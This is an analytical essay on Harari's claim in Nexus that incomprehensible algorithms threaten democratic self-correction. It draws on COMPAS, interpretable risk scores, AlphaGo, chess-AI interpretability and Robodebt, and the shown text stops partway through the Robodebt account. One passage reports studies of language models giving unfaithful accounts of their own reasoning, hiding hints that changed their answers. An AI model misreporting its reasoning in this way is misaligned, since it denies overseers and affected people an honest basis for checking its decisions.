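# Harari's claim in Nexus that unfathomable algorithms will undermine democracy

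## The argument in Nexus, step by step

*Nexus*, published in September 2024, is a history of information networks by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, best known for *Sapiens*. Harari begins by asking why people have gathered so much information and power but keep using both unwisely. He looks for the cause in how large numbers of people cooperate, not in the flaws of individual minds. The first part of the book deals with stories, documents, holy books and states, the second with computers, and the third with politics in a world of computers. In Chapter 9, "Democracies: Can We Still Hold a Conversation?", Harari claims that democracy is in danger when "unfathomable" algorithms make the decisions. He calls an algorithm unfathomable when people cannot follow how it reaches a decision even if they try.

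### Democracy as a network that corrects itself

Harari describes political systems by how information moves through them. In Harari and Gardels's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview for the magazine Noema, he calls a dictatorship a centralised network. All information is supposed to flow to one hub, where one person decides everything and sends out the orders. He calls a democracy a distributed network, in which companies, associations and private citizens make most decisions themselves and much of the information they exchange never passes through the capital.

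Democracies also have what Harari calls self-correcting mechanisms, institutions that find and repair the system's errors. Elections are the plainest example. In passages a reader copied out under the title *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, he describes an election as the network's way of admitting a mistake and trying something else. But a ruler who controls the courts and the press can win every election, so Harari also counts courts, the press and universities among these mechanisms. Each has internal checks. Scholars win promotion by exposing old mistakes, newspapers compete for scandals, and a judge who takes bribes can go to prison. The institutions also check one another, so a corporation that bribed enough scientists to disable peer review would still have to fear journalists and courts.

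Harari's historical cases compare systems that admit they can be wrong with systems that don't. The founders of the United States endorsed slavery and denied women the vote, but they left their descendants the means to undo both. The Bolsheviks held that individual members might err but the party could not, and they destroyed the elections, independent courts and free press that might have shown otherwise. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet officials suppressed the news and cut the phone lines of a nearby town. The Americans had openly shared the lessons of their own accident at Three Mile Island, even with the Soviets.

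According to the Australian Book Review's summary of the book, democratic institutions correct themselves because citizens have information and a vote. Harari's argument about algorithms concerns the information. Self-correcting mechanisms, he writes in chapter 9, "need to understand the things they are supposed to correct". He adds that being unfathomable helps a dictatorship, since nobody can hold it to account, but is "deadly" for a democracy.

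### The four steps

Harari does not number his premises. In order, they run roughly as follows.

1. Consequential decisions are passing from people to algorithms.
2. The reasoning of those algorithms exceeds human comprehension.
3. Citizens can hold power to account only if they can understand its decisions and challenge them.
4. So elections and courts may survive in form while losing their function.

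Harari states the first three premises. For the shift of decisions, he gives Gardels the examples of AI in banks deciding on loans, in companies on jobs, in universities on admissions and grades, and in armies on whom to bomb. (He also insists that such systems are agents, not tools, which is a further claim.) For the limits of comprehension, his example in *Nexus* is a move by the go program AlphaGo that its makers could not explain. He states the premise about accountability in a single sentence of chapter 9, writing that if citizens, lawmakers, journalists and judges cannot understand how the state's bureaucracy works, they can no longer supervise it, and they lose trust in it.

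The fourth step is a reconstruction, though a natural one, because it joins the idea of a democratic facade to that of incomprehension. Harari's sentence describes supervision failing, but not polling stations and courtrooms staying open regardless. He has expressed that idea elsewhere, about other causes. He told Gardels that dictators keep elections as a facade instead of abolishing them. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, in The Atlantic, Harari (2018) warned that "a facade of free choice and free voting" might remain while the public lost actual control, but there the cause was the manipulation of voters' feelings.

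Even so, the conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. The first two imply only that no one will understand some important decisions, and the third adds that citizens cannot hold power to account for those decisions. Concluding that institutions will become hollow requires two more assumptions. One is that elections and courts exist to hold power to account, which Harari supports with his account of self-correction. The other is that the incomprehensible decisions will be numerous or central enough to undermine the institutions as a whole. A country that let an inscrutable algorithm set parking fines, for example, would lose some accountability but still be a democracy. The premises do not establish this second assumption.

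The third premise is also ambiguous about who has to understand. Harari's sentence names four groups, and its natural reading is that supervision fails when none of them understands. A voter who cannot read the tax code can rely on a journalist who can. On that reading the premise is modest and fairly easy to accept, but the argument then requires a stronger premise about algorithms, that neither experts nor the public can understand their reasoning.

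Harari needs the strong version for another reason. He says that all bureaucracies, even good ones, are hard for people to understand, and he calls the officials of the Egyptian pharaohs and Assyrian kings "unfathomable". Modern democracies developed alongside large bureaucracies and survived. For algorithms to undermine democracy when tax offices and ministries did not, they must leave almost no one able to follow what government does, rather than just make it harder to follow.

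Harari issues a conditional warning, not a forecast. He writes in *Nexus* that if democracies do collapse, the likely cause will be "a human failure to regulate the new technology wisely" rather than technological inevitability. That passage is about algorithms taking over public debate, a related danger. But he also proposes remedies for unfathomable decisions, including public bodies that audit algorithms, and these would have little point if he thought the outcome was fixed. He does assert without conditions that a democracy nobody can understand cannot last. "Unfathomable algorithms will undermine democracy" is a fair summary of what he thinks will happen if nobody checks them.

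### A refused loan and a national budget

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of an algorithm's decision. She asks why, and the loan officer cannot tell her, because the model weighed a great many details together and no single one was decisive. In Harari's account, these details might include her phone's battery level or the time of day she applied.

She wants to object, but she doesn't know how because she doesn't know why she was turned down. If a clerk had used the wrong salary figure, she could send in her payslips, and if the clerk had rejected her because of her religion, she could sue. A judge could order the bank to explain itself, but would learn no more than she did. A member of parliament could summon the directors, but they don't understand the model either. She can still complain, go to court and vote in the next election, but none of these gives her a way to get the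 decision properly reviewed.

The bank example is the easiest version of the argument to picture, but it is a rather weak case about democracy, because Harari's sentence concerns the state's bureaucracy and a bank is not part of the state. The bank's refusal becomes a political problem only when courts and lawmakers can no longer enforce the rules they have made for banks, or when public bodies start to decide in the same way. The reviewer Stuart Jeffries notes that Harari's public-sector example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

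Harari's collective example is financial policy. He discussed it four months before the book came out, at the innovation summit of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks (BIS's *In conversation with Yuval Noah Harari*, 2024). The Sociable, a technology news site, quoted him asking what happens if AI makes finance so complicated that nobody understands it any more. His answer was an unprecedented political and social crisis, in which power could shift from humans to algorithms. In the book, he asks what happens to democracy when AI invents ever more complex financial devices and the number of people who understand the system "drops to zero".

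The four steps can apply to a budget as well as to the loan. In this example, a finance ministry lets an AI system set taxes and spending because its forecasts have been better than the economists' for years. Neither the minister, the central bank nor the opposition's advisers can explain why the system raises the sales tax one spring. Then unemployment jumps. The opposition can point to the unemployed, but it cannot identify the mistake and promise to undo it, as it would in an ordinary campaign. Its own programme has to come either from the same system or from guesswork. Voters throw the government out, but the same system writes the next budget.

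The budget example supports Harari's conclusion far better than the loan example does, because a budget is a public decision that binds everyone and can't be appealed to a higher office. It is also much more speculative. Harari raises the loss of understanding as a question, both at the summit and in the book, which is not evidence that any finance ministry is moving toward it.

### The second route, through populism

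In his sentence about supervision, Harari also says that citizens who cannot understand the state lose trust in it. In chapter 9 of *Nexus*, he develops this into another way that unfathomability undermines democracy. When people can no longer make sense of the world and feel overwhelmed by information, he writes, they become "easy prey for conspiracy theories" and turn for salvation to something they do understand, a human being. He considers the information network's growing unfathomability one reason for the recent wave of populist parties and charismatic leaders.

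Harari describes the next step in his earlier chapter on democracy. He takes his definition of populism from the political philosopher Jan-Werner Müller. A populist claims that he alone represents the people, and that anyone who disagrees is deluded or does not really belong to them. He therefore concludes that any election he loses was stolen, and that courts that rule against him and newspapers that expose him are elites protecting their privileges. Once enough citizens believe that these institutions care only about power, they stop trusting court verdicts, election results and news reports, and a strongman can take control. Harari notes the paradox that a movement that starts by warning against power-hungry elites often ends by giving all power to one ambitious person.

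Both routes lead to a state that can no longer correct its errors, but they depend on different assumptions. Algorithms hollow out elections and courts only if humans really cannot understand their reasoning, whereas people need only feel lost to turn to a strong leader. Even an algorithm that any competent auditor could explain would have that effect if the explanation never reached the public, or if the public did not believe the auditor. In the budget story, institutions keep working but achieve nothing, while a populist government attacks them openly with a mandate from voters.

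The populism argument is also the only part of the claim that Harari says is already happening, so it can be tested. If he is right, support for strong leaders should be highest among people who find government hardest to understand. His own historical account lends some support to the first link. He observes that bureaucracies that do good still often fail to win the public's trust, because outsiders struggle to tell whether they mean well.

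The later steps are weaker, partly because Harari also offers other explanations. He says nobody knows for sure why conservative parties in many democracies turned radical, but suggests the speed of technological, economic and cultural change. He recalls that three years of mass unemployment were enough to turn Germany's democracy into a dictatorship, and no algorithm was involved. His 2018 essay attributed the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump to a fear of irrelevance among people who still had political power but sensed that they were losing their economic worth. All of these causes could be at work together, but each one leaves less for incomprehension to explain, and Harari does not say how much he attributes to incomprehension.

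### The book's other warnings about democracy

Readers can easily confuse this argument with others in the same chapter. A review in the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, distinguishes the damage that bots and misinformation do to the free public conversation a democracy needs from the loss of transparency, accountability and self-correction that comes from transferring decisions to computers. SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* lists further dangers from the chapter: the invasion of privacy, the manipulation of individuals, and a job market that changes faster than people can retrain.

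These problems can occur separately. If engineers could explain every algorithm perfectly, bots posing as people would still flood political debate, win voters' trust and influence their opinions. A government that merged its medical, police and banking records would still have what it needed for total surveillance, however clearly it documented the database. But the loan and the budget would no longer be problems of the kind Harari describes. Conversely, a country with no bots and strict privacy laws could still hand its budget to a system that nobody understood.

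The two dangers overlap in social media ranking systems, which determine what millions of people see. Harari fears both that these systems reward outrage and that nobody can follow how they select content, and he means both when he writes of unfathomable algorithms taking over the conversation. He wants human institutions to vet the principles by which the systems silence some voices and amplify others.

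### Earlier versions, 2015 and 2018

In *Homo Deus*, which came out in Hebrew in 2015, Harari already expected authority to pass from people to algorithms. But he thought the threat to liberal politics was that algorithms would come to know people better than people knew themselves, rather than that people would fail to understand algorithms. Relying on one's own judgement, in voting or anything else, would then begin to look foolish. He made the same argument in an interview with National Geographic (2018) about "digital dictatorships", in which a tiny elite would hold all the power.

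The Atlantic essay of October 2018 is the closest thing to a first draft of the political argument, but it lacks the central premise that people lose the power to correct the state when they can't understand it. Harari already describes democracy and dictatorship as rival systems for processing data. He argues that in the twentieth century nobody could process all the information that a dictatorship gathered in one place, which is one reason why the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. Machine learning might reverse this because it improves with more data, so a government that took the DNA and medical records of a billion citizens would end up with better algorithms than one that respected their privacy. The essay also describes people handing over decisions to machines, but they do so because they have learned to trust the results, as they trust a search engine. Harari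 wrote then that AI would probably always obey its human masters, and that this was the reason to fear it. His main practical advice was therefore to regulate who owns data.

The missing premise had already appeared in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, the book from which the essay was adapted, published a month earlier. In its first chapter, Harari observed that computers had made finance so complicated that few people could understand it, and that soon perhaps nobody would. He asked what this would do to politics, and whether readers could imagine a government waiting humbly for an algorithm to approve its budget. He spent only a few lines on this before moving on to cryptocurrencies and taxes. In *Nexus* he returned to the example and argued that it should worry a democracy in particular, because its institutions cannot correct what they do not understand.

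## Whether algorithmic decisions are beyond human understanding

Harari's second premise, that the reasoning of algorithms is beyond human understanding, has to hold for experts as well as the public. Experts could understand many of the decisions that baffle the people they affect. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity. First, a company or a state may keep an algorithm secret. Second, the public may lack the technical knowledge to read it. Third, the algorithm may come from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit large amounts of data. Even a specialist with full access may not understand how such an algorithm works.

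Courts have familiar remedies when an algorithm is secret or when judges lack the knowledge to understand it. The legal scholar Chesterman (2020) points out in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that they can order a company to disclose its method and call experts to explain it if it is complex. Neither remedy works if the experts cannot understand the algorithm either, and only then is it unfathomable in Harari's sense.

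### Loomis and the secret score

Harari's main example from the courts is a case of secrecy. In February 2013, someone fired a shotgun at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin, injuring no one. Police spotted a car driven by Eric Loomis nearby and chased it until he crashed and ran. Loomis denied any part in the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the prosecution dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account.

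Before sentencing, the court received a COMPAS assessment, which draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its 137 questions include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Scores run from 1 to 10, and 8 or above counts as high. Loomis scored high on all three scales, which cover misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violence. Judge Scott Horne told him that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

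Loomis appealed. He argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed the answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his twelve earlier arrests, and could have disputed any of them. Judge Horne had also said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS.

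The justices did limit how courts could use the scores. A judge may consider one but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must include written warnings, among them that the method is secret, that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

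The ruling let Loomis correct the facts used in the calculation, such as his number of arrests, but not examine the calculation to learn how much an arrest counted. His expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

None of this shows that COMPAS is too complicated to understand. The computer scientist Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that experts designed it by hand, without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it. The court also lacked technical knowledge. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, since the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how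 it worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief on the history and accuracy of its product, although Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get".

Secrecy does damage even when the secret method is simple. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, based partly on its own formula, which approximated the scores and included race. Rudin objects that COMPAS probably works differently from that formula, and may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders had to argue over reconstructions of a calculation that COMPAS's developer could have published. Loomis is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can leave a defendant unable to challenge part of the case against him, but it gives little support to Harari's second premise, because ordering the developer to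 disclose the method would have solved the problem.

### Scores that anyone can add up

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College then tested whether the secret method was any better than guesswork. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The participants, who had little or no experience of criminal justice, predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that their pooled answers were right in 67 percent of cases, against 65.2 percent for COMPAS, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants saw seven facts about each person, while COMPAS used 137. A formula using only two, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, did as well as COMPAS.

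A later experiment found that lay people do not always predict reoffending as well as algorithms do. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the test and got nearly the same result, 64 percent for people and 65 percent for COMPAS. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after every guess whether they were right, which judges rarely find out. On three other sets of cases, algorithms did better than people, by the widest margin when people got no such feedback. In one set, Lin and colleagues gave people ten further facts about each offender and asked who was most at risk. The half of the offenders whom people ranked as riskiest included 58 percent of those who did reoffend, hardly better than chance. The figure was 74 percent for an existing risk tool and 80 percent for the researchers' own statistical model.

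That result restores some of the case for using algorithms in court, and it shows that an algorithm can beat human judgement without being unfathomable. The model that did best was a logistic regression, a standard formula that is easy to inspect because it gives each fact a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability.

Rudin argues that courts should therefore stop using black boxes. She reports that a list of three rules is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A machine-learning program found them by searching for the best short list, though they look like a rule of thumb. Another program produced the points score below, from *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016). The score estimates the chance that someone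 leaving prison will be arrested within three years.

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

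A 23-year-old man with two prior arrests, neither of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for his age, so his predicted risk is 73.1 percent. If he can prove that one of the arrests was somebody else's, he loses a point and his predicted risk drops to 50 percent. His lawyer can work this out on paper, and can also argue that the score is unfair to the young.

Now suppose that the prison service feeds the same five facts into a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. The network has 10,801 adjustable numbers. The prison service could publish all of them, and the lawyer could recalculate the man's score exactly, but the network is so complex that she still couldn't find a number that shows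 how much an arrest counts. An arrest might count for a great deal at age 23 and very little at 30.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She is sceptical of the usual alternative, which is to use a second, simpler model to explain the first. If the simpler model agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, its explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and nobody can be sure which those are. She also doubts that Europe's legal right to an explanation requires the explanation to be accurate. Her claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as ages, debts and arrests. That covers bail and parole, and quite possibly the bank loan in Harari's example. For images, she accepts that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has brought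 major gains.

Recent evidence from Spain mostly supports her. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built points scores from more than 17,500 releases and found them significantly more accurate than RisCanvi, with smaller gaps in error rates between groups. They also designed the scores so that progress in rehabilitation can only lower them. Part of the improvement may come from the larger dataset, which had seventeen times as many cases as RisCanvi's. RisCanvi is also a logistic regression, so beating it does not show that a points score would match a neural network.

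However, many scores can be equally accurate overall and still rate a particular prisoner differently. He could then understand perfectly why one score rated him high-risk without knowing why the prison chose it over another that would have rated him low. Singh and Castillo found less disagreement of this kind than the theoretical worst case, and they suggest giving each prisoner the lowest rating that any of the equally accurate models produces. Publishing a model would have let people notice this problem but would not have solved it.

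The second premise is therefore false if it means that algorithms for decisions like these must be unfathomable. A court or bank that uses a method nobody can follow could usually have chosen one that people can understand.

### Why move 37 is a better example

AlphaGo is a much stronger example for Harari. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, but it was exceptionally strong. The programmers could not say why the program chose that move. Secrecy cannot explain this, because they had the code and every number in the network. Lack of expertise in go cannot explain it either, because some of the people most qualified to judge a move were watching. And because the move was good, nobody could dismiss it as a malfunction.

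Even so, what works in go may be a poor guide to government. A player who doesn't understand a move can still see who wins. Chesterman compares this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs that work in trials even if nobody knows quite how. He thinks legal decisions are different, because their legitimacy depends on the reasons as well as the result. Harari's budget is somewhere in between, because voters can see unemployment rise but can't see what would have happened under another budget.

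Move 37 also does not show whether people could have understood the program with better tools. A group that included DeepMind researchers studied that question using AlphaZero, a successor that taught itself chess without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, had found that many human chess concepts could be detected in the activity inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not have.

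The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and searched for patterns of internal activity that were consistently stronger along the line it chose. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the pattern and checked whether it improved on new ones. They then discarded patterns that human games could account for just as well as AlphaZero's own games. Together, the two filters removed more than 98 percent of the candidates.

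Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved. The player with the lowest initial score went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, and the player with the highest went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, the key move was a quiet bishop move that provoked a small weakness and made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. A grandmaster called one such plan useful but "not natural".

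The experiment had only four players and no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that some puzzles were easier than others, or that the players had simply learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It does undermine the idea that humans cannot learn what machines discover. But the filters kept only concepts that could be taught to another machine, so the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's play is unteachable. The grandmasters learned from examples. The method does not describe the concepts in words, and the researchers admit that their own descriptions may miss part of each one. Learning from examples can be enough to play chess, but not to do the job of a judge or a finance minister, who has to state reasons.

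Work on another chess program suggests that much of what such programs do is hard to describe. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network of 270 million adjustable numbers that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers, which account for its superior play. The lower accuracy shows only that the human ideas they tested for fit those layers poorly, not that people could never learn better ones.

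### What language models reveal about themselves

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, are far bigger than these chess networks and deal with almost any subject people write about. Rudin's remedy is not available for them, because no points score can do the same work. Interpretability researchers can find patterns inside a language model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and can strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the output changes. They can sometimes trace how the model reaches a particular answer.

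*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which did not match what they had traced. They reported that their tracing method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

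Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, so it may not give citizens the explanations that Harari says they lack. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, another Anthropic study from 2025, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and picking out the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, but the problem persists with newer ones. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

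The second premise is therefore strongest for the systems that are spreading fastest, though only as a claim about what people can understand now. These systems also change Harari's story of the refused loan, in which the loan officer has no reason to give. An officer with a language model could give the woman a plausible reason, but neither of them would know whether it had anything to do with the decision.

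An auditor could learn more by changing one detail of the woman's application at a time and running it through the model again. If the decision changed when her debt was $1,000 lower, she would know that the debt mattered in her case. Rudin warns that the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ between applicants, so the test would not give the auditor the general rule. But it would give the woman something specific to dispute, even if nobody understood the model.

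## Whether citizens must understand a decision to hold power to account

Harari's third premise is that people can hold power to account only if they understand its decisions. The case of the auditor helping the refused borrower already casts some doubt on this.

Suppose a benefits office stops a man's payments. He might want an explanation of how the office reached its decision. He might want a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is right, and which the office could supply even if it had decided by tossing a coin. He might also want to contest the decision before a tribunal that can reverse it, or to vote out the minister.

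Citizens can hold power to account in some ways without understanding how a decision was made. Voters regularly punish governments for recessions whose causes economists still argue about. A tribunal that hears a person's case afresh can apply the law to his payslips and reach its own decision without knowing how the first one was made. Even Eric Loomis, who never saw the COMPAS formula behind his risk score, could correct the facts that went into it.

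Understanding matters more for correcting a whole system. A tribunal that reverses ten decisions knows those ten were wrong, but somebody has to work out what they had in common to find out whether another ten thousand are wrong too. So democracy needs every voter to be able to help remove a government, and everyone affected by a decision to be able to contest it, but only some people need to understand how the system works. They could be judges, auditors or journalists, as long as they reach their conclusions independently of the government.

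### Why good results may not be enough

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher (2016) argues that a legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people participate in it and comprehend it. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in those decisions. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the scope for both participation and comprehension. He models the argument on David Estlund's case against rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund holds that even if the wisest citizens governed better than everyone else, other citizens could object that the grounds for the decisions were not open to them.

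Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is free shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know what the system is for, and it wastes less than the old arrangement by type of product, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that public administration will go the same way, starting with algorithms that are easy to follow and adding others until nobody can follow the whole system.

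He doesn't think it is enough for citizens to know an algorithm's general purpose, for instance that it picks out likely tax evaders. The state can use force against the people the algorithm picks out. If the state regards them as moral equals, it must let them scrutinise the factors the algorithm relies on, though not every technical detail.

Danaher has more trouble with who does the scrutinising. If experts review the algorithms, most citizens will have to take the experts' word, and rule by algorithm becomes rule by experts. He acknowledges that citizens already defer to experts about most things, but argues that this is a compromise people should overcome if they can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

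That answer makes Danaher's argument less useful to Harari. If existing democracies already fall short of Danaher's standard, falling short does not by itself destroy them. Danaher asks whether citizens have good reason to accept the decisions that bind them, whereas Harari also claims that unfathomability is deadly to democracy. Danaher also does not want to dismantle the algorithmic systems. He thinks they could collect more tax and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, and that people must weigh these gains against the loss of comprehension.

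Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that whoever governs them has the right to do so and is following proper procedures. A real government could meet this standard. Lazar imagines a town that secretly uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. She may be telling the truth about her appointment, but nobody can check. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority.

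On this view, those who govern owe explanations mainly to the public, and only partly to the person affected. An agency must be able to explain any decision when someone asks, but need not explain every one. Citizens need to know which rules a model applies, what data it was trained on, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse the result, and which people are responsible, but not how the model works internally. An auditor could establish much of this for a black box. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes a similar position. It calls opacity "a legitimacy deficit" but accepts "credible substitutes" for reasons, and does not require that people be able to dissect every output.

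Still, Lazar thinks something is lost when a community relies on models that even scientists don't understand. He compares such a community to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are good. This argument is probably the best philosophical support for Harari, because it applies even if the algorithm governs well. But it describes only a partial loss of self-determination, and Lazar says explicitly that nobody has to understand everything to be self-determining.

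He also answers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation. Like Chesterman, he thinks that medicine, where this seems true, is a poor guide to government. Patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own, but citizens don't always have that reason to trust officials. Governments also can't always check whether they were right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a risk score, nobody will ever learn what the defendant would have done if released.

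### Markets, officials and juries

People have never understood most of what governs them. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a 2023 essay for The Economist that large language models belong to an old class of impersonal systems, including markets and bureaucracies, that process more information than any person can grasp. They developed the comparison in a 2025 article for Science with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. Nobody can trace all the decisions behind the price of bread, yet democracies tax bakers, break up cartels and subsidise flour, mostly by watching results.

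Officials' reasoning is no easier to inspect than an algorithm's. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics were applying a double standard by demanding that algorithms reveal their workings when no one demands this of people. People often work out their reasons after making a decision, and may be wrong about them.

Some respected democratic institutions don't give reasons for their decisions. In England and the United States, a criminal jury normally announces its verdict without explaining it. Elections, Harari's main example of a self-correcting mechanism, also produce results without stated reasons, and politicians spend years arguing about what the voters meant. Citizens accept both because they know the procedure: who may serve or vote, what the jurors heard, and who counted the ballots.

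Harari can't dismiss the comparison, since *Nexus* says that bureaucracies are hard to understand. His best reply is that people can question human institutions. An investigator can put an official under oath, compare her answers with her emails, and ask her colleagues. Lazar answers Zerilli in much the same way, arguing that an institution can report what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had authority to decide, none of which requires access to anyone's private motives.

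This reply is good but incomplete. Officials can lie under questioning, and no investigator can rerun an official's decision with one fact changed, as an auditor can with a model. Even if an agency's model is a black box, investigators can still question the people who bought it, decided which tests it had to pass, and chose to keep using it when complaints arrived. They may learn only that those people didn't understand it either.

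### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that citizens may gain little from an algorithm being easy to understand. The scheme was meant to find people on benefits who had earned more than they declared. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's extract from the official inquiry's final report, a computer compared the income a person had declared with the income employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

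Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, $13,000 in all, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly declared that she was earning nothing. The system averaged the $13,000 over 26 fortnights and treated her as having earned $500 in each, including those when she had no job. If $500 was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the system calculated that she had been overpaid and owed money. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the calculation was legally as well as factually wrong. An expert who reported to the inquiry wrote in The Conversation that averaging worked especially badly for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

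The government had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff calculated by hand. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned the same year that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

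After pilots in 2015, the online system began operating fully in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, whereas staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. Many also received a 10 percent penalty. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

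In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister that averaging was producing false debts. Within weeks newspapers were reporting many examples. The scheme still continued for almost three more years, and most of the institutions that might have corrected it failed to do so.

- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then used the report to defend the scheme.
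- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish.
- A law firm advised in a draft of August 2018 that averaging was unlawful. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it.
- Voters returned the government to office in May 2019.

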